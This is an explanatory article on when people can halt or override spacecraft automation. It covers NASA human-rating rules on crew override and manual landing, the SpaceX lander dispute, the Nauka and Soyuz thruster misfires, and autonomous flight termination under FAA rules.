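Controllers could change only the communications schedule within minutes. This schedule was a file that told the capsule which antenna to use and when. Contact time on NASA's relay satellites might become available just before controllers needed it, so they had certified tools in the control room for building a new file. They could also use the inhibit, advance and jump commands during the flight, because these were already part of the software and did not change the stored plan.

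### Waiting for approval outside the station

Starliner is designed so that the crew normally takes no action during the flight except to release the parachutes after landing. A person has to do this because NASA was concerned that the software might release them before touchdown. An early release would be far worse than a late one, which makes this a clear case for requiring human consent.

The uncrewed test flight had another planned point of consent near the space station. NASA would not let Starliner enter the *keep-out sphere*, a zone around the station, until the capsule had shown that it could control its attitude precisely and hold its position. The sequencer was to stop the capsule outside the sphere. Once the ground teams were confident that everything was working, they would send the command to advance to the next step. If they sent no command, or if the radio link failed, the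 capsule would stay outside.

The controllers planned to run raw measurements from the capsule's sensors through separate navigation software on the ground, so they could check its position independently before approving its next move. If they had relied only on the position the capsule calculated, an error in that calculation could have affected both the automation's next move and their decision to approve it.

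During Starliner's approach, the station's crew would also have monitored its data and commanded an abort if the capsule went beyond set limits. The onboard software was meant to act first, and the ground team was ready to act if it did not. The 2019 flight never reached this point because the capsule had used too much propellant earlier in the mission, so its planned hold outside the sphere was not tested in flight.

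### Safe mode and critical sequences

When a spacecraft is out of contact, software usually has to trigger the halt. According to Craig and colleagues, the Carruthers spacecraft responds to a serious fault in two stages. It first turns to face the Sun and rolls slowly. If that isn't enough, it enters safe mode and switches off its scientific instrument. Controllers can also put it into a safe configuration before they investigate.

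When a spacecraft enters safe mode, its fault software normally stops releasing the routine sequence of stored commands, because the next command might turn the spacecraft away from the Sun or switch an instrument back on. A spacecraft built to the ECSS standard could do this by automatically sending the same "disable" command that the ground uses when a fault occurs.

Controllers usually have to find what triggered safe mode, restore the equipment and load a new sequence rather than resume the old one. Under the ECSS rules, commands disappear from the schedule as their times pass. The remaining commands were written for a spacecraft with its instrument on and its camera pointing at a target, and safe mode has changed both.

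For a few operations, stopping would do more harm than most faults. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If a fault interrupts the burn and the spacecraft turns to face the Sun, it may fly past the planet, still working, and never get another chance to enter orbit. Engineers therefore treat orbit insertion as a *critical sequence*, one that must continue through faults. A typical design blocks the fault responses that would interrupt the burn and has a backup computer ready to continue it.

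During an engine burn, fault protection can still shut down whatever the burn doesn't need. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case on an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. A camera is taking pictures during the burn when the spacecraft begins to use more power than expected. The fault software interrupts the camera's work, and the onboard planner reschedules it for later. The case illustrates how an automatic inhibit can protect a critical sequence that a general halt would ruin.

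Starliner has a critical burn of its own soon after launch. The Atlas V releases it on a path that is not yet a sustainable orbit, so the capsule cannot safely coast at that point and has to fire its engines to stay in space.

Designing a sequence to continue through faults protects it against broken equipment but not against a mistake in the plan. If an engine burn is planned with the wrong direction or start time, a backup computer with the same instructions will repeat the error. Blocking the usual fault responses also removes some protection that might have limited the damage. Engineers must therefore decide before the burn which faults are serious enough to stop it.

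## When astronauts may take control from the computer

On a crewed spacecraft, the people who may have to stop the automation are often aboard. NASA certifies a spacecraft as *human-rated* when it judges the craft safe enough to carry astronauts. To qualify, the craft must meet rules on when its crew can take over from the computer.

Two documents contain these rules. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), issued as standard 8719.29, covers crewed spacecraft in general. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) contains closely matching rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit. Its rules apply to lunar landers but not to the Orion capsule or its rocket.

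Both derive from an older NASA directive, NPR 8705.2. The 2023 standard copied its requirements unchanged from that directive because NASA had decided to keep technical requirements out of its directives. The copying seems to have left at least one error, since the standard refers readers to the wrong paragraph for the crew's power to inhibit an automatic abort. NASA's experts proposed many changes, but the agency put them off until a future revision that would also account for its newer partnerships with companies. The deep-space rules date from March 2021, and the current revision, B, took effect in May 2024.

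### Overriding the software

Under paragraph 4.4.2 of the standard, the crew must be able to manually override "higher level" automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophic event. NASA defines a catastrophic event as a death or permanent disability, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either.

"Higher level" refers to decisions that affect the whole vehicle, such as starting an abort or switching modes. The crew doesn't need a switch for every component. Explaining a related rule, NASA notes that an astronaut probably couldn't work the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several of them together.

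One reason for the override is that, according to NASA's standard, it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. The vehicle must therefore have some way to limit the harm if it does, and an override is one such way, provided the crew has time to use it.

The exception exists because a handover can be more dangerous than the fault. For example, the crew might block the software from switching from a failed flight computer to its backup because the warning looks false. They have time to check the warning if the spacecraft is coasting, but if it is ten metres above the Moon with its engines running, a second without steering could destroy it.

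The rule doesn't list the situations in which the exception applies. The programme's managers decide these together with NASA's technical authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety and crew health. Their decision depends largely on the spacecraft's design, because a slow or complicated handover is dangerous in more phases of flight than a quick one. On Starliner, for example, ground controllers could take the spacecraft completely out of automated control only in calm phases.

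### Steering by hand

A second rule, paragraph 4.5.1, requires the crew to be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and *attitude*, the direction it points. The standard calls this ability fundamental to crew survival.

Spacecraft automation is usually divided into three parts. *Navigation* works out where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. *Guidance* chooses the path to the target. *Flight control* moves the engines and thrusters to follow that path. The most robust arrangement gives the crew an independent flight control system, so that they can still steer if any of the three fails. At a minimum, NASA requires that the crew be able to bypass guidance, command the existing flight control system themselves, and fly any path that this system can produce.

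Both documents rule out designs that only let the crew choose from options presented by the automated guidance. Under such a design, a pilot might select one of three landing sites on a screen, but the computer would still control the route. The pilot could not fly to a fourth site or correct the course if the computer had miscalculated the lander's position.

The standard makes an exception for the part of the climb from Earth within the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet. There a rocket has to keep its path and angle within narrow limits, or the air will overload or overheat it. The crew can usually get those limits only from the guidance system. NASA reasons that manual control has no benefit if the pilot can only copy the guidance system's commands.

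Bayt's version has no exception in the requirement itself, although a note repeats the argument about the climb from Earth. The notes also exempt phases in which nobody can steer, such as a descent under parachutes. A powered landing on the Moon fits neither case, so a lander without manual control would need a waiver.

Manual control also has to be usable. The crew needs displays, instruments, video or windows that show what the vehicle is doing, and NASA requires engineers to test these in a cockpit. The vehicle must also handle well, which test pilots rate on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 (best) to 10. A fully working spacecraft has to score 1 to 3, the accepted standard for most flying in military aircraft. A rating of 4 to 6 may be acceptable if the task is inherently hard or a failure has degraded the controls.

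Astronauts can activate a control by accident, so NASA requires the vehicle to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by any operator, including those on the ground, without a catastrophe. This must hold even if another part of the vehicle has already failed. Controls can also fail, as an abort switch did on Apollo 14.

### Automatic capsules with crew override

Starliner belongs to NASA's commercial crew programme, which pays companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA required automatic flight with crew override for practical reasons. The capsule had to make its first test flights, in 2019 and 2022, without a crew. Astronauts can also be ill, or aboard the station while their capsule is docked. For such times, NASA's rules require remote control from the ground or another spacecraft where the mission or safety requires it. But functions that keep the crew alive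 must also work without contact with Earth, so neither the automation nor the crew's override can depend entirely on mission control.

During Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, propulsion failures near the station temporarily left the capsule without full control of its movement along three axes and rotation about them (six degrees of freedom), according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA administrator Jared Isaacman praised the professionalism of the crew and controllers who got the capsule through it. The episode supports keeping people able to intervene, but it also shows a limit of manual control, because a pilot who takes over from a faulty guidance system still depends on the same thrusters.

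NASA and SpaceX had an earlier disagreement over how directly crews should control Crew Dragon. SpaceX wanted to rely on touchscreens alone, while NASA asked for a more direct way to fly, according to Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026). They compromised by putting manual flight controls on the touchscreens. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA also gave SpaceX a waiver from the manual control requirement. The waiver may have covered only some phases or functions, since crews can steer the capsule from its screens.

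### Who may start an abort during the climb

During a launch, an abort pulls the capsule away from its rocket and brings the crew back to Earth. NASA requires that the onboard software, the crew and ground control each be able to start one.

On Starliner, whether the computer or people decide to abort depends on how much time there is to respond. If the rocket is failing, the computer starts the abort, because an explosion or loss of steering can develop faster than a person can react. The standard requires automatic aborts for crewed launches in general, and the software must respond to signs of an impending catastrophe as well as to the failure itself. If the problem is in the cabin, the crew or ground controllers decide. A slow air leak, for example, may give them enough time to judge whether it is safer to continue to orbit or return immediately.

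People may also have information that the software lacks. NASA says it lets both the crew and the ground start an abort because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. An astronaut can smell smoke, and an engineer on the ground can compare readings that no abort limit covers.

If ground staff use the flight termination system on a crewed flight, their command must also trigger an abort automatically, and the system must delay the explosion until the capsule has had time to get away. This way, ground staff don't have to send two commands in the right order.

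The crew can also override automatic aborts. In principle, they could stop an abort triggered by a false reading, but they would first have to recognise that the reading was false, and there is seldom time for that when a rocket is failing. The override is more useful when a fault develops slowly, or when the crew already knows that a sensor is bad and inhibits the abort that depends on it.

NASA doesn't let designers count a launch abort system as protection against the failure that makes it necessary. If a rocket explodes and the capsule escapes, the catastrophe has still happened, and NASA's standard warns that no design can guarantee the crew will survive every such failure.

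### Stopping a spacecraft that is arriving

An uncrewed spacecraft can also endanger a crew. When one approaches a crewed vehicle, the crew must be able to monitor its path and send it basic commands. NASA requires at least hold, continue and breakout. A breakout is an abort that ends the approach and moves the vehicle away. It is unrelated to the breakout of the Shuttle's ground sequencer. Space station crews also use a retreat command.

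| Command | What the arriving vehicle does | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops and keeps its distance from the station | Navigation and thrusters, for as long as the hold lasts |
| Continue | Resumes the approach | Navigation and thrusters |
| Retreat | Backs away to an earlier waiting point | Navigation and thrusters |
| Abort, or breakout | Fires its thrusters to leave on a path clear of the station | Thrusters, long enough to finish the burn |

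A hold preserves the chance of docking that day, but its safety depends on the equipment maintaining it. If the vehicle's navigation is wrong, the vehicle may drift toward the station while its computer shows it as stationary. The crew then has to command it to move away. To notice the drift, they need an independent check of the vehicle's position, like the one planned for Starliner's approach.

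Bayt extends the crew's authority beyond docking. A newly attached spacecraft whose software still treats it as a free flyer might fire its thrusters and turn the whole assembly. The crew must therefore be able to command it until its steering system has been made safe and the joined vehicles control their attitude together. The deep-space rules also apply on the Moon's surface, where astronauts must be able to monitor the descent of an uncrewed lander coming down near them and send it commands to prevent a catastrophe.

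### The disagreement over SpaceX's lunar lander

NASA is paying SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers for Artemis, its programme to return people to the Moon. SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship vehicle. In March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in an audit, *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004), that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about how much control the lander's crew would have during landing.

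*The Mars Tax*, a Space Review opinion article critical of the choice of Starship, quotes extracts in which the auditors note that human-rated vehicles must let the crew take manual control in every phase of flight. ArcaMax quotes another extract, which describes manual control as a key element of the lander's certification and part of "an essential crew survival strategy".

SpaceX's position is harder to establish because the company appears not to have published a description of any manual controls for the crew. According to Lega Nerd, it wants to rely almost entirely on automatic guidance. The auditors wrote more narrowly that the two sides disagree on whether SpaceX's approach to landing meets the intent of the requirement. This suggests that the crew would have some controls and that the dispute is over whether they are enough. Under the rule against menus, a screen for choosing among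 landing sites would not meet the requirement, but a hand controller that set the lander's tilt and rate of descent could.

The auditors took the "worsening trend" from NASA's own tracking of the risk. They were concerned because the *critical design review*, where engineers settle a design in enough detail to build and test it, was approaching. If the two sides had no concrete solution by then, the auditors wrote, the review might "lock in automation as the only available landing method". The alternative was a late design change, which would put the schedule at risk. The auditors judged that either outcome made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to stay on schedule.

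SpaceX could not approve such a waiver itself. Under Bayt's rules, the head of NASA's exploration systems directorate must endorse it and is accountable for the risk. Four other officials or their delegates must also agree: NASA's safety chief, its chief engineer, its chief health and medical officer, and the director of the Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based. Even so, refusing a waiver becomes harder once the hardware exists and a landing date depends on it, because the officials would have to weigh a missing safety feature against months of redesign.

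Crew Dragon's waiver is a weak precedent for granting one to the lunar Starship. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* explains that SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried astronauts, while the lunar Starship will have no comparable record. The auditors recommended that NASA review the earlier waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

### The case for letting the crew land it

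The best-known examples are from Apollo, whose crews used manual control in all six lunar landings. On Apollo 11, the computer was taking the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders, so Neil Armstrong flew on to smoother ground. He adjusted the lander's attitude and rate of descent while the software controlled the thrusters and engine. This is roughly the minimum manual control that NASA now requires, in which a person takes over guidance while the software still handles flight control.

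Trained crews found a use for manual control on all six Apollo landings, at sites that planners had studied beforehand. Apollo's computers couldn't recognise boulders, but this record doesn't prove that six automatic landings would have failed, because a pilot who takes over as a precaution leaves no evidence of what the computer would have done.

The case for letting astronauts take control is stronger when no one can rescue them. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* states that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface. A capsule pilot in Earth orbit can often back away and try again the next day, but a crew descending to the Moon with faulty guidance has minutes or less to act. Mission control can't steer for them in the last metres because its radio signals take more than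 a second to reach them.

According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday issue 276*, Chinese astronauts practise manual landing in a simulator of their Lanyue lander that lets them override the automatic touchdown, and engineers are using their comments to improve the design. Lanyue is smaller and simpler than Starship, so its controls don't show that flying Starship by hand would be safe.

### The case for leaving it to the computer

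SpaceX has defended its lander as "the fastest path to returning humans to the surface of the Moon", in an update quoted by the blog Behind the Black, but that is an argument about schedule. The company does not appear to have explained why it limits manual control, though NASA's documents contain many of the arguments that could be made for doing so.

NASA makes an exception for the climb from Earth, where it accepts that manual control is useless if the vehicle has little room for error and the crew can only follow the computer's directions. The last seconds of a Starship landing may be similar. The lander is 52 metres tall, with its crew compartment at the top, and the auditors worried that its momentum could tip it over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole.

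Starship's height matters because a hovering lander moves sideways by tilting, which turns part of its engine thrust sideways. For a tilt of angle *θ*, the sideways acceleration is *g* tan *θ*, where *g* is the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 metres per second squared. A tilt of 5 degrees gives about 0.14 metres per second squared, so a pilot needs about seven seconds at that angle to cancel a sideways drift of 1 metre per second. The pilot must then bring the vehicle upright before it touches down. At 5 degrees, the top of Starship is about 4.5 metres to one side of its base, compared with about 0.6 metres for the 7-metre Apollo lander.

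A tall, heavy vehicle also tends to turn slowly, so a pilot who sees no immediate response may push the control further and then have to correct in the other direction. A computer can measure the motion many times a second and allow for the delay. Because the cabin is high above the ground, the crew would probably depend on cameras and displays, and a fault in the sensors that feed them could give both the pilot and the computer wrong information.

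Astronauts will also have difficulty practising manual landing, which they will have to learn largely in simulators. SpaceX must land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon before carrying astronauts, but this will test the automatic landing, and with a lighter vehicle than the crewed version. The Space Review also cites a 2025 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that delays to Starship might leave astronauts without the time or facilities to train properly on its controls. This could make losing the vehicle and crew during landing more likely. A manual backup that the crew has barely practised might add little safety, and switching to it at the wrong moment could spoil a landing that was going well.

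Instead of steering, the crew may be able to abort the descent. NASA requires a lander to be able to do this without help from Earth and return its crew safely. But Bayt makes abort coverage of the whole descent only a goal and lets the programme decide how much to cover. If the guidance is at fault, an abort that uses the same guidance may also fail.

These arguments make a good case for automatic landing as the normal method, but a weaker one for having no manual alternative. The requirement doesn't oblige anyone to fly a routine landing by hand, and it allows the flight control system to make the rapid corrections that keep the vehicle balanced while the pilot decides where it goes. Whether a manual backup would make Starship safer depends on how likely the guidance is to fail in a way the crew can notice and correct in time, and how likely a crew is to take over when it shouldn't. Neither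 NASA nor SpaceX seems to have published estimates of these probabilities.

### Where the dispute stands

In May 2026, two months after the audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed over whether the crew could override the automation during descent as required. Neither appears to have announced an agreement since.

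NASA has changed the missions involved in the dispute over manual control. Artemis III, once planned as the first landing, is now a test in Earth orbit in 2027, and the first landing has moved to Artemis IV. In *NASA’S Human Landing System*, slides for a 2026 space congress, lander programme manager Creech gives early 2028 for that landing and leaves open which lander will make it. The slides mention SpaceX's tests with crews operating its systems but not the dispute. They list a critical design review among Blue Origin's milestones but not SpaceX's.

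The orbital test can check docking and the crew's work on board, but it does not include a descent to the Moon. On 22 October 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that NASA's independent safety advisers would soon recommend that the agency re-examine its plans for the Artemis IV landing. Choosing Blue Origin's lander for that mission would not by itself settle how the crew takes control, because the key decisions on its manual controls were still pending at the time of the March audit.

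## When a human halt would arrive too late

Some faults do their damage before anyone can stop them. The delays added up for the valve at 12:00 apply to any human halt, which prevents the harm only if it meets this condition, with all times counted from the moment the fault begins:

*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time to transmit* + *time to take effect* < *time until harm*

The time needed to detect a fault includes the delay before data about it reach a person. The time needed to decide includes any check that the reading is real, and the time needed to transmit the command includes any wait for a radio link.

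The table works through three invented cases.

| | Rocket veering off course | Module firing its thrusters against a space station | Rover driving toward a steep slope on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 second | 1 minute | 12 minutes for the signal to reach Earth |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Transmit | 0.1 seconds | 64 minutes until the next ground station | 12 minutes |
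| Take effect | 0.9 seconds | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Total | 5 seconds | About 70 minutes | About 29 minutes |
| Time until harm | 8 seconds | 20 minutes | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

The launch controller succeeds with three seconds to spare, but taking three seconds to check a second tracking source would use up that margin. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, gives guidance on these delays in *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021). Hardware delays are typically under a second. The human delay is usually the largest and varies a lot. Safety officers tend to take longer when the rocket seemed to be working normally just before the fault.

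In the station's case, deciding faster wouldn't help, because the controllers have to wait for the ground station anyway. They could spend an hour on the decision without delaying the halt. To halt sooner, they need another way to send the command.

A Mars rover moving at 4 centimetres per second would reach a slope 20 metres away in 500 seconds. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. Even at 4 minutes each way, controllers would have only 20 seconds to recognise the danger and send a stop command. At 14 minutes each way, the rover would travel about 70 metres before the command arrived, so it has to detect the slope and stop by itself.

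### Nauka and the 70-minute wait

Nauka, a Russian laboratory module of about 20 tonnes, docked with the International Space Station on 29 July 2021. About three hours later, its thrusters started firing as if to pull it away from the station.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 a.m. | Nauka docks |
| 12:34 p.m. | First warning in Houston, by the flight director's account |
| About 12:50 p.m. | Nauka's thrusters stop |
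| About 1:20 p.m. | Controllers have the station back under control |
| About 1:45 p.m. | Next chance to send Nauka a command |

The last three times are estimates calculated from durations that the flight director, Zebulon Scoville, gave afterwards. NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) reports that the flight control team noticed the firing at 12:45, 11 minutes later than in Scoville's account.

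Scoville first wondered whether the warning was false, but then saw the thrusters firing on the video monitors, according to EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling*. Houston could not command the module, which took direct commands only from ground stations in Russia. Controllers had not yet set up a command route through the station because Nauka had only just docked. The next pass over Russia was about 70 minutes away. "So, no way to stop MLM [Nauka]," Scoville wrote on Twitter. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) reproduces his posts.

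The controllers could only push back with other thrusters, first those on Zvezda, another Russian module, and then those on a docked Progress cargo ship, which added thrust and had better leverage. Scoville described this as a "force fight" in which the station was outmatched. Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes, and he didn't know why. A command sent on the next pass would have arrived nearly an hour later.

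NASA first reported that the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but later put the total at about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The station then turned back through 180 degrees to its normal position. The rotation never exceeded 0.56 degrees per second. Even at that rate, 540 degrees takes 16 minutes, so the station was probably still turning after Nauka's thrusters had stopped. Without air to slow it down, a spacecraft keeps rotating until something pushes the other way. Even after a prompt halt, the controllers would still have had to cancel the rotation.

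NASA said that the crew was never in danger. Scoville, who had declared a spacecraft emergency for the first time in his career, was glad to see the solar arrays and radiators still attached. The Russian flight director Vladimir Solovyov blamed a brief software failure for mistakenly triggering a command to fire the engines for withdrawal. In October, SpaceNews reported that neither agency had explained the cause any further.

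The dangerous interval began at docking, when Nauka's thrusters could still fire but nobody could send it commands through the station. NASA's deep-space rules address this by giving the crew command of a newly attached vehicle. Another remedy is a switch that cuts power to the thruster valves once the module has docked. It would need no radio link and, if it were separate from the module's computer, could also stop thrusters fired by a software error.

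### What stopped the Soyuz thrusters

The station lost control of its attitude again at 5:13 a.m. Eastern time on 15 October 2021. Russian controllers had begun a planned test at 5:02 of the thrusters on Soyuz MS-18, a docked spacecraft due to take three people home two days later, and the thrusters kept firing after the test should have ended. Controllers regained attitude control within 30 minutes, according to NASA's *Crew Work and Station Attitude Update Before Soyuz Crew Departure*. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that the station had tilted 57 degrees.

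NASA's update doesn't explain what stopped the thrusters. Flight director Timothy Creamer told the station's astronauts soon afterwards that the thrusters had probably reached their propellant limit, but added "we haven't got confirmation". *Errant Russian spacecraft thruster firing tilts space station by accident again* quotes him and describes the reason as unclear. Seradata's *International Space Station destablised as Soyuz MS-18 engine burn lasts too long* (2021), published the same day, states as fact that the thrusters had reached the limit.

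The thrusters most likely stopped because the test reached its propellant limit. Later accounts describe an automatic cutoff that worked once the test had used its allotted propellant, and they attribute the long firing to an error in the instructions sent to the Soyuz commander. The spacecraft landed safely on 17 October, so it still had enough propellant for the return. That is consistent with a limit but doesn't prove one, because the thrusters could have stopped for another reason with propellant left. NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, were still looking for the root cause when the crew landed, and they don't appear to have published a joint finding since.

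If the limit did stop the firing, it did so without anyone having to notice the fault or send a command. But it protected the Soyuz better than the station, which had already lost attitude control. A limit based on how far the station had turned might have ended the test sooner.

### Limits set in advance

When a halt can't arrive in time, people can make the decision earlier and store it on board. The simplest form is a limit on time or propellant. Suppose a thruster uses half a kilogram of propellant per second and a test should last 10 seconds. The test needs 5 kilograms, and a limit of 6 kilograms would stop a runaway firing after 12 seconds. A limit of 5.1 kilograms would stop it sooner, but a thruster running slightly strong could then reach the limit before a healthy test finished.

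Engineers have to choose what to limit as well as how much to allow. A propellant limit preserves the reserve for the journey home, while a time limit is easier to check because it needs only a clock. Either one works only if the computer can still stop the flow, which requires a second valve upstream if the first has jammed open.

Limits also have to suit the phase of flight. A rover that reaches a limit can usually stop and wait, but a capsule returning through the atmosphere cannot pause. Its stored fault response has to keep it pointed correctly as it descends.

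### Timers for a silent radio link

A *command-loss timer* triggers an automatic response when a spacecraft has received no valid command for a set period. Each valid command from Earth resets the timer. If it runs out, the onboard software treats the silence as a possible problem with the spacecraft's own radio or pointing. The software may then switch to a backup receiver, turn an antenna toward Earth or enter safe mode, and try other combinations until a command gets through.

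The timer has to be longer than any planned silence. If controllers normally contact a spacecraft every two days, a seven-day timer allows for two missed sessions with some time to spare. A one-day timer would interrupt the mission before every session. Before a longer gap, such as when the Sun blocks the signal, controllers have to extend the timer or accept the interruption.

A timer of this kind restores contact so that people can intervene again, but it is far too slow to stop a thruster. Rockets use a much shorter timer, which starts when the safety system loses all tracking data and ends the flight when it reaches zero.

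Data loss is hard to interpret. A sensor may have failed on a healthy rocket, and destroying that rocket would create danger for no reason. The rocket may also have broken up already, or be flying off course with a damaged computer. The FAA's guidance therefore bases the countdown on where the rocket was when the data stopped:

- If it was already too far off course to achieve anything useful, the flight should normally end at once.
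- If it was flying normally, the timer should allow for ordinary dropouts but run out before the rocket could reach a place where it would endanger the public.
- If it was over a populated area, the system should wait until a normally flying rocket would have passed it.
- Once the rocket has reached orbit, losing data should not cause an abort.

### What a spacecraft may do alone

Timers and limits each cover a single quantity. For longer periods without contact, a mission team also needs rules about which actions the spacecraft may take. On 6 April 2026, Artemis II's Orion spacecraft passed behind the Moon and lost contact for about 40 minutes. It lost contact again during reentry, when hot, electrically charged gas around the capsule blocked radio signals.

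Eurasia Review argues that a spacecraft's permissions for such periods should be more exact than "continue unless someone objects" and should specify where it may go, which kinds of action it may take, which reserves it must keep and which decisions need new approval. For example, a rover that loses track of its position could resume an approved route once its own checks have re-established where it is. It would need new approval to enter unassessed terrain or use its emergency power reserve.

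With narrow permissions, a rover may miss a short-lived event because it must wait for approval before using its camera. The team can reduce this risk by approving certain kinds of observation beforehand. In 2022, software on NASA's Perseverance rover chose rocks to examine according to goals the mission's scientists had set.

A late command can also do harm when contact returns. Suppose controllers order a hold while a spacecraft is coasting, but the command doesn't get through until the spacecraft has begun a necessary engine burn. An order that was right when they sent it is now dangerous. An expiry time on the command helps only if the situation changes as controllers expected. It is safer for the spacecraft to report its current state, and for controllers to confirm or cancel the waiting commands before any run.

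### An officer with a destruct command

Rocket launches allow the least time for a halt and, in the United States, have some of the most detailed rules. A rocket's flight termination system halts the flight by shutting down the engines or firing explosive charges. The charges cut open the tanks of a liquid-fuelled rocket or the casing of a solid-fuelled one, so that the rocket loses thrust and breaks up.

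For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided when to use the system. Radar and the rocket's own transmissions gave the rocket's position and speed, and a display showed its *instantaneous impact point*, where it would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Engineers drew lines on the map around protected areas. If the impact point was about to cross one, the officer sent coded radio commands to receivers on the rocket. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the officer destroyed its two solid boosters, which were still flying.

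Some simplified arithmetic shows why a few seconds matter. A rocket at a height *h* of 20 kilometres is climbing at *v* = 400 metres per second and moving sideways at 300 metres per second. If its engines stop, and leaving out air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it falls for

*t* = (*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives about 117 seconds, so the rocket comes down 35 kilometres away. Now suppose a fault tips the rocket over, and its engines add 20 metres per second of speed toward a town every second. The impact point moves toward the town by about 2.3 kilometres per second. With a total delay of five seconds, it moves almost 12 kilometres before the thrust stops. With a delay of one second, it moves 2.3.

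Engineers must place the line at least that far from the town, plus room for scattered debris. Some officers train to act before the rocket crosses the line, which shortens the delay but requires them to predict the violation.

### How an onboard unit decides

An *autonomous flight termination system* makes the same comparison on the rocket. It has its own computer, separate from the one that steers, and usually gets its position from satellite navigation. Many times during the flight, it goes through a cycle like this:

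1. It reads the rocket's position and velocity, each with three components.
2. From these it calculates the impact point and other quantities that its rules need.
3. It compares the results with limits that engineers stored before launch.
4. If the rocket has broken a rule, it shuts down the engines or fires the charges.
5. If it has no valid data, it starts or continues the data-loss countdown.

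The limits may be boundaries on a map for the impact point, a highest and lowest altitude, or restrictions on the rocket's direction or the steepness of its path. Some work as gates, which the FAA calls conditional limits. Before the rocket flies over a continent, for example, the unit may check its acceleration, tank pressures and rate of turn, and end the flight over the sea if the readings are outside the expected range. For a rocket going into orbit, an important test at the last gate is whether it can still reach an orbit whose lowest point is above 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres).

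SpaceX tested such a system on an experimental booster, which destroyed itself in August 2014 after a bad sensor reading sent it off course. By 2017, both main US launch ranges, in Florida and California, were using autonomous systems for SpaceX's rockets. Rocket Lab flew the onboard and ground-based systems together on four flights of its small Electron rocket before relying on the onboard one in December 2019.

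An onboard unit acts faster and also needs less equipment and fewer people on the ground, so a range can support more launches at lower cost. It also works where a command from the ground might not get through. Rockets flying south from Cape Canaveral pass close to Miami, and their exhaust can block the radio signal from the launch site. SpaceX flew this route in August 2020 with an autonomous onboard unit.

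Even after a quick decision, a halt can take a long time to work. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the charges fired, but the vehicle did not break up until about 40 seconds after the estimated time of the command. That delay, the last term in the timing condition, was far longer than an officer would have needed to decide. SpaceX redesigned the system.

### What people decide before launch

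When an automated unit replaces the officer, people make the decisions in the months before launch. Engineers first work out every path on which the rocket could still achieve something useful. They simulate faults, estimate where debris would fall and set the limits, with a margin for the system's delay. They also decide how long the unit may go without data and when it should switch itself off.

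The unit normally switches off before the rocket reaches orbit, because an accidental explosion there would leave debris in space. On a vehicle that lands, the unit may switch off before touchdown to protect people on the ground.

The rules can use only information that the unit will have. An officer may act because a rocket looks "obviously erratic", but a computer needs a measurable sign, such as a growing oscillation or an impact point that has stopped moving. The FAA accepts the officer's judgement as protection against failures nobody foresaw. For foreseeable failures, it requires other rules and considers numerical limits far more reliable.

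People also still decide whether to launch. Under *Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License* in the US federal regulations (eCFR), the licence holder is responsible for public safety during the launch. The licence holder keeps that responsibility when a computer makes the destruct decision.

### The US rules

Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers licensed commercial launches and re-entries. The eCFR's *Safety Requirements* allow an operator to start a launch only if all risks to the public meet set criteria. The eCFR defines a flight safety system to include the work of any people who operate it, so the rules on aborting a flight apply to both officers and onboard computers. In both cases, the limits must allow for the full delay between breaking a rule and ending the flight.

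Whether a rocket needs such a system depends on its *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. Engineers calculate this number for areas the operator doesn't control, without counting the protection the safety system would provide.

| Expected casualties from the worst foreseeable failure | Safety system required on this ground |
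|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | None |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | One that meets the general rules for safety-critical systems (section 450.143) |
| Above 0.01 | One that meets the stricter rules for high reliability (section 450.145) |

A value of 0.01 means one casualty, on average, for every hundred failures of that kind. An operator can also avoid the requirement if the vehicle has proved reliable enough to satisfy the FAA. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) explained to operators in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that the older Part 417 had several sections of detailed instructions, while Part 450 sets results to achieve and no longer requires a flight safety system for every mission.

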